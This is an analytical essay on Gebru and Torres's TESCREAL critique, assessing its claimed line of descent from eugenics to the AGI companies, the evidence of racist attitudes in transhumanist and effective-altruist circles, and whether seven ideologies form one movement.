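# The TESCREAL critique: Gebru and Torres on eugenics, artificial general intelligence and existential risk

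## The paper and the seven ideologies it groups together

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven schools of thought with a following in the technology industry: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it while writing "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", which the journal First Monday published in April 2024. They argue that the seven belong to one family descended from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. They think this family's ideas largely explain why companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could do nearly any intellectual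 task at least as well as a human. They also argue that the effort to build AGI is already doing harm.

### The authors and the history of the paper

Gebru studies bias in AI systems and co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit for Black researchers in the field. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), Google fired her after she refused to withdraw an unpublished article on the dangers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

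Torres, who has written a history of Western thinking about human extinction, was a transhumanist, effective altruist and longtermist for roughly a decade before turning against all three. At Truthdig's live event *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* in July 2023, Torres gave three reasons for the change: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than expected, and studying utopian movements that had turned violent.

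The paper was Gebru's idea. She wanted to write about how eugenic thinking had shaped the wish to build AGI, and she approached Torres, who knew the literature from having contributed to it. While drafting, they had to list four or five movements each time they mentioned someone like Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to establish the study of extinction risk. Torres proposed the acronym to replace the list, with the initials in roughly the order in which the movements appeared.

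The argument reached the public more than a year before the paper did. On 23 January 2023, Torres began a Truthdig essay series, *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, with a piece on Bostrom and longtermism. That year Gebru spoke about the joint work at a machine-learning security conference, under a title close to the paper's, and at Stanford on 15 February. The Stanford talk already included the comparison with eugenics, the pairing of utopia with apocalypse, and the call for "well-scoped, well-defined systems". Newspapers had picked up the acronym by June, when Torres explained it at length in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

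The paper came out on 14 April 2024 in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), volume 29, number 4. It appeared alongside sympathetic work. In *Introduction for the special issue*, the editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to constrain what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications.

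### AGI and existential risk

There is no settled definition of AGI. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide that follows the paper section by section, lists four. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, defines it as a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person in real time. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook describes it as a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited the first book on AGI, published in 2007, describe it as a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings.

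A machine could pass the first of these tests and fail the last. Gebru and Torres think this vagueness also matters for safety, because engineers test a product against the job it is for, and they have nothing definite to test in a system meant for every job. They call such a system "unscoped".

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A disaster that killed nobody could qualify if it caused such a loss, so what counts as an existential risk depends partly on what one counts as potential. Torres told the Truthdig audience that Bostrom first defined the term by reference to transhumanism, and a year later widened it to include the explicitly utilitarian aim of producing as much value as possible. Torres therefore reads "reducing existential risk" as "raising the odds of a posthuman utopia". But many people fear that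 AI might kill everyone for reasons that don't depend on any such vision of the future.

### The seven ideologies

The dates and founders that follow are mostly those in Globaia's guide, which simplifies the paper for a general audience.

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, for example by living much longer, thinking better and perhaps acquiring new senses. Transhumanists look forward to posthumans, who would be our descendants or creations and have far greater capacities than ours. Julian Huxley, a biologist and prominent eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but the modern movement took shape only in the late 1980s. Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to give the movement a more academic footing. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and regards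 the next three ideologies as variations on it.

Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 and built their outlook around "extropy", an imagined opposite of entropy, which is a measure of disorder in physics. Extropians wanted intelligence, order and lifespan to grow without limit, and trusted free markets over governments to achieve this. The institute closed in 2006. Torres concedes that the ideology is mostly defunct, but keeps the E in TESCREAL because later movements absorbed its values.

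Singularitarians expect technological change to outrun human comprehension at a moment they call the Singularity. In the best-known version, an AI becomes good enough at designing AI to improve itself, each improved system does the same, and machines soon far surpass humans in intelligence. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined the term "Singularitarian" in 1991. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another Extropian, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. In his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045.

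Gebru and Torres use "cosmism" to mean the modern doctrine of Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), although the name goes back to Russian thinkers of the late nineteenth century. Goertzel foresees humans merging with machines, uploading their minds to computers, spreading to the stars and eventually engineering spacetime. Gebru learned what cosmism was when she read the 2007 book on AGI for the paper. Goertzel's stated wish for a "transhuman AGI" helped persuade her that the link with eugenics was direct, although she had expected a less direct one.

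Rationalism here means the outlook of the online community around LessWrong, not the philosophy associated with Descartes. Yudkowsky founded the website in 2009 for people who want to reason better, chiefly by learning probability theory and catching their own biases. Many members decided that advanced AI was the most important thing to reason about.

Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. William MacAskill and Toby Ord were the central figures in the Centre for Effective Altruism, which took shape in Oxford in 2011 and first focused on global poverty. One of EA's better-known ideas is "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate the surplus. According to Globaia, the movement's career-advice arm now ranks technical AI safety research and AI governance as top causes.

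Longtermism grew out of EA. It holds that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The strong form, which Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2019), makes it the overriding one. The word dates from 2017, but the reasoning goes back to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003). In a passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom allows a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives, which gives 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. (Bostrom's own figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is 10²⁰, lower than his premises imply.) The 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty count for very little in such a calculation, and this alarms Torres, who distinguishes longtermism from ordinary long-term thinking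 about, say, the climate or nuclear waste and favours the latter.

### Why one bundle

Torres compares the seven ideologies to suburban sprawl, in which towns have grown into one another until nobody can find the borders. Each movement arose from earlier ones, and the same people often shaped several of them. Bostrom, for example, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, anticipates the Singularity, knows Goertzel well and helped to found longtermism. His Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

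In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) lists four properties that the paper ascribes to the whole group: a common ancestry with overlapping membership, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes inherited from eugenics, and great influence, especially among technology billionaires. The belief in utopia and apocalypse allows Gebru and Torres to group bitter opponents together. "Doomers" expect advanced AI to end in disaster by default, while "accelerationists" want it built as fast as possible. According to Torres, both camps want a future of digital minds, immortality and space colonisation, and they disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

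The grouping depends on the same people having, on the whole, held these views together, not on the views logically implying one another. When Gebru suggested that a utilitarian habit of maximising runs through all seven, Torres agreed, but added that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Someone can also fit the definition of effective altruism by donating malaria nets without endorsing mind uploading.

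Torres's essay in Truthdig uses "TESCREAList" in two senses, which cover different numbers of people. Near the start, it means someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies. Later, it means anyone "linked to more than one" of them, a much weaker condition that a grant or a conference talk might satisfy. Critics have objected to this looseness, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all.

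### The question, the sources and the argument

In Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. They draw on primary texts by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and on the money that connects organisations, and secondary histories of eugenics, transhumanism and related movements. These sources are well suited to tracing who said what, who paid whom and where an idea came from. They are less useful for finding out how many engineers at an AI company share a founder's hopes, which would take surveys or interviews.

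The argument runs in five steps.

1. **Descent.** Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the rest of the bundle grew up around it. The ideal of AGI therefore has eugenic ancestry.
2. **Unity.** The seven ideologies share people, money and beliefs to such a degree that they amount to one movement, and this movement gave the leading AGI companies much of their early funding and their sense of purpose.
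3. **Persistence.** Racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism, together with the old preoccupation with IQ, remain widespread in the movement.
4. **Harm.** The pursuit of AGI yields unsafe systems that hurt marginalised groups and centralise power, and talk of "safety" and extinction helps the companies to evade accountability.
5. **Remedy.** Researchers should stop trying to build a machine for everything and make well-defined, well-scoped systems instead.

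The remedy depends very little on the first three steps. Someone who has never heard of Huxley can accept that a system without a defined task is hard to test. Gebru makes almost the same argument in an interview for AI Now Institute's *frugal ai*, where she contrasts the "one giant model" approach with the engineering principle of building specific tools for specific contexts. The claim of descent proves little about the present unless the claim of persistence also holds, since people can adopt an idea and discard what was wrong with it. The second step connects the intellectual history to the companies building AI systems.

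According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone who pursues AGI subscribes to these worldviews, and that people working on it may not see how close they are to the communities that hold them. Gebru said in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning (the technique behind current AI), long had no part in the bundle, and that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI brought deep learning researchers and the bundle's adherents together. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the ideologies the other, "no less integral" part of the explanation.

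Even with these concessions, the texts make causal claims of differing strength. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that a framework with eugenic roots motivates "much of" the goal of building AGI. Torres, in a later reference-work entry, *TESCREAL*, goes further, saying that the race to build AGI emerged in order to fulfil a cosmic mission of realising utopia. Letters, manifestos and funding records from a handful of founders could establish the weaker claim. The stronger claim also requires some reason to think that commercial rivalry alone would not have produced much the same race.

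## The claimed line of descent from eugenics to artificial general intelligence

### From Galton to Huxley

Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of breeding better human beings. His followers pursued both positive eugenics, which encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, and negative eugenics, which stopped people whom eugenicists judged unfit from having any. Negative eugenics led to forced sterilisations. *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, the Truthdig essay with which Torres opened the 2023 series, reports that California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979.

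Gebru and Torres call this movement the first wave of eugenics and date the end of its decline to the 1970s. Their second wave began in the 1990s, when, in Jaiswal's summary, genetic engineering and biotechnology made it theoretically possible to improve people within one generation. Second-wave eugenicists can offer a technology to individual customers instead of influencing who has children with whom and waiting for the results. Gebru and Torres hold that the aim survived this change of method and continues in transhumanism.

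The link between the two waves is Julian Huxley, but accounts of his role disagree about dates. According to Globaia's guide, he developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962. That cannot be right, because the guide also dates his popularising of the word to 1957, the year of his essay "Transhumanism". Torres's Truthdig essay quotes a passage on believing "in transhumanism" and dates it to 1950, and Torres has elsewhere pointed to a 1927 book. Huxley probably did not invent the word. The historians Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak traced it to a 1940 paper by the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall. If they are right, the 1927 book may contain the idea without the word.

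None of this weakens the argument much. Huxley was vice-president of the Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944, so he was a committed eugenicist before he adopted the term, whichever date is correct.

More importantly, Torres concedes that Huxley, after watching the rise of Nazism in the 1930s, concluded that eugenicists should reject racism. He still believed that some hereditary traits deserve to spread and others don't. But Huxley is the link between the two waves, and he had rejected one of the main attitudes that the later movement is supposed to have inherited. Any racism among the Extropians probably reached them some other way.

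### From the Extropians to the AGI companies

Three decades separate Huxley's essay from the founding of the Extropy Institute in 1988, and Torres connects them mainly by resemblance. Huxley wrote of humanity "consciously fulfilling its real destiny", and Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond present humanity. This similarity doesn't show where the Extropians got their ideas. Torres's later reference-work entry also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, whose followers wanted to conquer death and travel to other worlds. Those goals are closer to the Extropians' than anything in Galton.

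From the 1990s on, the links are individual people, and the evidence for them is much better. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky at first meant his Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence, not to warn against one. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that his team might build one by about 2008. Goertzel took the term "AGI" for his 2007 book from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky wants OpenAI shut down, so its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no obvious reason to flatter him. But Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* reports that Altman has credited Yudkowsky with having "got many of us interested in AGI" and with being "critical in the decision" to start the company.

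So a line of descent does run from the Extropians to the companies, but it is harder to say what was passed down. Galton wanted better-born children, Huxley wanted the human species to direct its own evolution, the Extropians wanted to escape the limits of biology, and the companies want to build a machine. The last of these aims no longer involves heredity, which was the whole subject of eugenics.

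Gebru and Torres answer that the preoccupation with intelligence persists. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, restates the point, arguing that the TESCREAL bundle depends on first-wave ideas of IQ and that most of its adherents dream of a machine more intelligent and rational than any human. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) fits this argument unusually well. In it, Microsoft researchers assessing the model GPT-4 took their working definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. Linda Gottfredson had drafted that statement during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray discussed race and IQ. However, the definition itself is about reasoning, planning and learning quickly, and one can use it to describe a chatbot without believing anything about the heredity of human groups.

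### What the history leaves out

Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores parts of AI's history that do not fit it. We can test the second claim by looking at people who wanted or expected general machine intelligence before the Extropians existed.

Alan Turing is the first of them. In a doctoral thesis on Turing's claim that machines will think, Goncalves (2020) argues that Turing was a realist about it and believed a thinking machine would one day exist. Goncalves adds that the future Turing foretold can be seen as a dystopia as much as a utopia. Gebru and Torres treat this pairing of utopia and dystopia as a distinguishing mark of the bundle, but it was already present in Turing's predictions around 1950, and he has no part in their genealogy.

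Five years later John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the Dartmouth summer project and gave the field its name. Emily Bender, a critic of the AGI companies and Gebru's co-author on the paper about the dangers of large language models, traces the name to grants and academic rivalry. Bender (2026) calls "artificial intelligence" a marketing term from the start and says McCarthy needed a label that would appeal to funders, cover a mixed set of problems and keep his group apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. By 1960 Wiener was warning that a machine might efficiently pursue a purpose we had specified badly.

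I. J. Good is the hardest figure to fit into the claimed line of descent. He was a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, and in his mid-1960s paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" he predicted that self-improving machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". He had thus stated the central idea of singularitarianism more than twenty years before the Extropy Institute opened.

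Lazar had also blamed the shortage of serious engagement with Gebru and Torres's work on their social media attacks. Torres replied that the framework is "relatively new" and that scholars are using it more and more. Torres added that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that the movement is dangerous and often racist enough to justify being upset. The reply addresses the complaint about tone but not the one about history.

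A better reply is that by the 1990s most AI researchers had retreated to narrow problems, and the people who revived the general ambition, named it and persuaded founders to pursue it came disproportionately from the Extropian circle. I think that is largely true, but it concerns who revived an old goal, while the paper's thesis is about where the goal came from.

Several works from 2026 connect AI with eugenics, but they give the genealogy less independent support than one would expect from their number. *Whose Safety?* reaches its conclusion through the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the supposedly universal "Man" of Western thought leaves out Black people, but it takes the history from Gebru and Torres. The documentary *Ghost in the Machine* also draws on the TESCREAL framework. *Disabling Intelligences* approaches the subject through disability, and this approach does not depend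 on the Extropians. The practice of ranking people by mental capacity did some of its worst damage to disabled people.

### The evidence that old attitudes persist

The best-known evidence cited is an email that Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, sent to the Extropian list in 1996. In it he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence's bluntness and thought it was true. He added that most people would hear it as hatred, and he used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. He concluded that such "unabashed objectivity" might be a poor way to communicate with outsiders. The thread was about offensive styles of communication, which partly explains the slur but not the claim about intelligence.

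Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the archive. In *Apology for an Old Email* he called it disgusting and said that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He attributed some disparities in cognitive capacity to unequal access to schooling, nutrition and health care. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area, and that he would leave that debate to others.

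Torres concludes from this that Bostrom probably still holds the view, but that goes beyond what Bostrom wrote. He repudiated the email as a whole and then declined to reject its factual premise. He may believe the premise, doubt it, or want to stay out of the argument, though it is strange to leave that question open in an apology for the email.

Oxford University told the student newspaper Cherwell that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible", and opened an investigation. In August 2023, according to the extract Bostrom has posted, the investigators told him that they did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The Centre for Effective Altruism also condemned the email. Ordinary effective altruists disagreed. The discussion around *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* includes both the complaint that his apology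 was defensive and cowardly and the reply that he should not have to lie about "an ambiguous evidence base".

Another member of the list wrote that he would most like to see the white and black races separated, though some subscribers objected, as some had objected to Bostrom. Others worried in 1996 that the media would brand transhumanists as neo-eugenicists. Bostrom describes the list as unmoderated and full of offensive nonsense, and a few posts from it show what its members tolerated, but not what most of them believed. A text by the Extropians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is worse, because an organised group decided to publish it. In 1997 the group announced on its website, and in a pamphlet for new students, that the average woman and the average minority student there were less intelligent and ambitious than their peers.

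Torres doesn't rest the case on one old email either, and says that a single statement should not define a life. Torres relies on what Bostrom wrote afterwards, beginning with *Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper that made "existential risk" a field of study. The paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among the dangers. "Dysgenic" is the eugenicists' word for the opposite of eugenic. The worry is that if less intellectually able people keep having more children, humanity may become "less brainy but more fertile".

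Truthdig quotes the passage only up to that point. In the next paragraph, Bostrom notes that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century. He adds that parents will soon be able to choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, and that natural evolution is too slow for dysgenic pressures to matter before other developments make them moot. He classes the scenario as a "crunch", in which humanity survives but never regains or surpasses its technology. He thinks a crunch much less likely than a "bang", or sudden disaster, and advises readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking. The statement in Globaia's guide that he listed dysgenic pressures "alongside nuclear war" is accurate but misleading, because he gave the two very different weight.

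The full passage does not entirely clear Bostrom. He tried to rank the risks in each group by likelihood, and he put this risk above the possibility that the technology proves too hard. Within three paragraphs he also moves from a first-wave fear to a second-wave remedy, genetic choice by parents, which illustrates Gebru and Torres's thesis very well. In a 2017 chapter, Bostrom and his long-time collaborator Anders Sandberg repeated that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated in many societies, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of those papers argued that earlier studies had missed the trend partly because they left out non-white people.

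The evidence linking the movement to Charles Murray varies in strength. Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu used *The Bell Curve* as their source on how IQ relates to poverty, crime and dependence on welfare, which shows reliance on Murray's data but not necessarily agreement with his views on race. The Rationalist blogger Scott Alexander went further in a leaked email, calling "human biodiversity", the doctrine that groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, "probably partially correct". The podcaster Sam Harris has defended Murray's claims at length, but the ties Torres cites between him and the movement are shared stages, podcast appearances and a blurb for a MacAskill book, which are evidence of tolerance at most.

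At least one of Torres's examples counts against the claimed line of descent from eugenics. In 2019 Yudkowsky was alarmed by falling IQ scores in Norway, but he rejected the eugenic explanation. He remarked that scores had fallen within families, so the decline could not be due to immigration or dysgenic reproduction.

Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a way of scoring people called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". A person with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only those with an IQ of at least 120 could earn any for IQ. People working on global poverty or climate change scored low, and people working on AI scored highest. The story depends on Cremer's account, which describes a test and not the metric's adoption. If it is accurate, the example goes beyond private opinions, because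 somebody at a central institution of the movement thought it reasonable to score people's usefulness and deduct points for average intelligence. This is closer to first-wave eugenic thinking than most of what the Extropians posted.

Gebru and Torres call such attitudes "pervasive" in the community, but this kind of evidence can't establish that. It comes from searching decades of writing for damaging passages, without comparing them to what other academics or engineers of the period wrote. The record does support the narrower claim Torres makes at the end of the Truthdig essay, that not everyone in the community holds these views but influential members have expressed, promoted or tolerated them.

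### Whether voluntary enhancement is eugenics

Transhumanists reply that they reject what made eugenics evil. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, mostly Bostrom's work, condemns both the coercion of the old programmes and their "racialist and classist assumptions". In his apology, Bostrom addressed whether he supports eugenics and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He noted that bioethicists sometimes use the word so broadly that it covers genetic screening of embryos in fertility treatment, a legal and routine practice in Britain and the United States. He favours wide parental choice, including some choices that count as enhancement.

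Other philosophers with similar views accept the label "liberal eugenics". As Robert Sparrow describes it in *A not so new eugenics*, liberal eugenics would be pluralistic and scientifically sound, and would respect the rights and welfare of individuals. Sparrow thinks it is still too close to the old eugenics. He criticizes Savulescu and John Harris, who argue that parents have a moral obligation to enhance their children. If there is a best child one could have, he argues, every parent ought to aim for much the same child, and the promised pluralism disappears. If all parents met this obligation, the result would be a world not very different from the one eugenicists wanted a century ago.

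Sparrow's argument applies only to those who believe in an obligation, not to those who merely want parents to be free to choose. But freedom of choice doesn't cleanly separate the old eugenics from the new. Positive eugenics had often relied on encouragement, and Truthdig notes that Savulescu once argued for compulsory "moral bioenhancement", the use of biotechnology to make people behave better.

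Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "eugenics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) observes that the literal meaning, "good birth", is a suitable goal for any prospective parent, while the historical meaning includes forced sterilisation and mass murder. Gebru and Torres need a definition between the two. If the word covers every attempt to have healthier children, it includes transhumanism but also taking folic acid. If it requires coercion or racial hierarchy, it excludes most transhumanist writing. The two waves most plausibly share the belief that more intelligent people are better people to have, and one can object to that belief without settling the definition. Some in the movement see the danger of repeating the historical programmes. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay on LessWrong, starts from the cruelty of those programmes and tries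 to work out an ideology of reproductive genetics that would avoid it.

### What an origin can prove

Rejecting a view because of its origins is the genetic fallacy. Galton also invented correlation, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. Critics who accuse Gebru and Torres of this fallacy have a point that the genealogy alone doesn't discredit the views. But the paper also claims continuity of content, and its abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, states that the old discriminatory attitudes remain "as a result" of the eugenic roots. If those attitudes are present now, they can be criticized regardless of where they came from.

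The weak point is the causal claim in the words "as a result". Racism was common in the 1990s, and an Extropian could have picked it up without Huxley. Where hereditarian ideas visibly enter this literature, they come through citations. Bostrom and Sandberg cite old studies of fertility and IQ, and Sandberg and Savulescu cite *The Bell Curve*. That is a real line of descent from eugenics, but it runs through research on intelligence testing rather than the transhumanism of 1957. It also stops well short of AGI, since none of those citations is about building machines.

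*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) suggests a way to keep the criticism without condemning AI safety for its claimed ancestry. It borrows from political philosophy the distinction between a concept, such as justice, which nearly everyone endorses in the abstract, and people's rival conceptions of it. The ideas that Gebru and Torres attack belong to one conception of AI safety, which has its own view of AGI's place in human history. Someone can reject that conception and still want AI to be safe. They can then argue about which conception is better instead of whether AI safety as a whole is morally tainted.

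## Whether the seven ideologies form one movement

The worst of that evidence came from an Extropian student, a Rationalist blogger and someone designing a score at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It counts against a longtermist today only if they all belong to the same movement as the longtermist. Gebru and Torres argue that they do, because the same people and donors appear across the ideologies and because the ideologies share a vision of the future in which AGI brings either paradise or doom.

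### Overlapping people and organisations

At the Truthdig event in 2023, Gebru explained the single acronym by saying that these people "all go to the same conferences" and take part in one another's movements. We can check part of this against Globaia's guide, whose affiliations follow a table in the paper. The guide lists 18 people under the seven headings. Bostrom appears under four, Yudkowsky under three, and More, MacAskill and Ord under two each. The other 13 appear once.

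Without Bostrom, nobody on the list connects effective altruism and longtermism to the other five ideologies. The only name under Cosmism is Goertzel, who appears under no other heading, although the guide elsewhere calls him a transhumanist and a participant in Extropianism. The guide is a simplification, and a longer list would surely show more links, but much of the overlap depends on Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Shared organisations add less than one might expect, because Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which comes under three headings, and Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which comes under two.

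The ties look denser among Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists. Andrew Critch, for example, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, with the support of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. According to the fund, Critch also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, worked as a research fellow at MIRI and traded at Jane Street, a firm popular with people who earn to give. But Gebru said at the event that these groups, the "REAL" letters of the acronym, do not have to be transhumanist, though longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. That is a considerable concession, since Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle.

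### Shared donors

Jaiswal lists eight current and former billionaires whom the paper links to the bundle: Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Tallinn, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, Sam Bankman-Fried and Marc Andreessen. Together they have supposedly contributed "tens of billions of dollars" to it.

The individual sums are smaller. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, puts Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute at $665.8 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and that Tallinn's fund added $1.6 million in matching money. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Musk and Thiel had funded DeepMind. She also said that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from the bundle's billionaires, mostly from Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency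 founder whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

Gifts of this size would probably not add up to tens of billions without large pledges or investments in companies. An investment is weaker evidence of belief than a gift, because the investor may just want a return. Bankman-Fried's money, for example, bought shares in Anthropic.

A gift is better evidence of the donor's views than of the recipient's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2026 shows Tallinn and Moskovitz jointly giving $203,000 to a network for research on the theory of AI agents, which fits the TESCREAL bundle well. They also gave $30,000 to a conference on applied category theory, a branch of mathematics, but that is not a good reason to call its speakers TESCREALists.

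Some of the same people have funded both sides of the argument about AI. MIRI wants the companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. Gebru finds the same pattern in Musk's career. He funded DeepMind, warned of catastrophe after Google bought it, and then helped found OpenAI. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and launched his own company, xAI.

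### The charge of secular religion

Torres grew up in an evangelical household and has said that transhumanism later filled "a religion-shaped hole". For Religion News Service, Torres drew several parallels with religion. Believers expect immortality, an end to suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens". The Singularity resembles the Rapture, and an AI apocalypse resembles the Last Judgement. People who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who wrote about these ideologies in *Tech Agnostic*, considers them more influential than most of the world's religions.

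Gebru uses the phrase "secular religion" to explain why the ideas appeal to rich and powerful people. In her account, a billionaire hears that humanity needs his intellect and his fortune to save it from catastrophe, and that racial discrimination in his factory is a small matter by comparison. Nobody tells him to stop being a billionaire or to give his money to people alive now. She also speculates that scientists such as Bengio may take up the fear of extinction because it makes them feel important.

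It is not unusual to have an eschatology, the religious term for beliefs about how everything will end. TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), which approaches the subject from religious studies, counts ordinary political optimism as one. Brennan similarly notes that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. The distinctive belief here is that one invention will lead to either paradise or extinction. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both held this belief, though many effective altruists who buy malaria nets have not.

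We also can't tell from religious parallels whether the danger is real. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* compares fears of superintelligence to the coming of Gog and Magog, the crisis that precedes messianic redemption in Jewish thought. One could just as easily compare a forecast of nuclear war to Armageddon, even though nuclear missiles are real.

*The Great Idolatry*, a blog essay that its author introduced to effective altruists online, uses Gebru and Torres's genealogical method against them. The author groups their assumptions under a rival acronym, R9PRESENTATIONALism, and traces their attack on millenarian belief to polemics that Catholics and royalist Anglicans wrote against Calvinists. These supposedly led, through the Romantics, to the environmental and anti-globalisation activists of the 1990s. One reader asked whether the essay was satire, and the author admitted leaving out the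 citations. Taken seriously, it has the same weaknesses as the argument that the seven ideologies descend from Galton, because it relies on resemblance and a Catholic ancestry wouldn't make the criticism false.

### Yudkowsky and Andreessen

Counting doomers and accelerationists as one family is the most surprising part of the grouping. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity. He wants to halt the research indefinitely and has supported a hypothetical treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it, even nuclear powers. Andreessen, a venture capitalist, writes that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". He regards slowing AI down as "a form of murder", because it would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

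Their quarrel is bitter. After someone threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Yudkowsky condemned the violence and partly blamed accelerationists. Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for what their followers did, and posted a photograph of Charles Manson.

Brennan, a Rationalist writer who criticizes the acronym, nevertheless finds that both men share four assumptions: human minds are not special or unique, the future will get very strange very quickly, AI is among the technologies that matter most to that future, and intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, whose common belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

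Torres makes the fullest case that the ideologies form one family in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written soon after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. The name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, plays on "effective altruism". The movement's main theorist, Guillaume Verdon, thinks that the universe favours whatever uses up energy fastest, and that civilisation should therefore climb the Kardashev scale, whose three levels are using all the energy of a planet, a star and a galaxy. Longtermists want to maximise value rather than energy use, but Ord has also written about climbing the scale, and proposed a fourth level at which a civilisation would harness the whole accessible universe.

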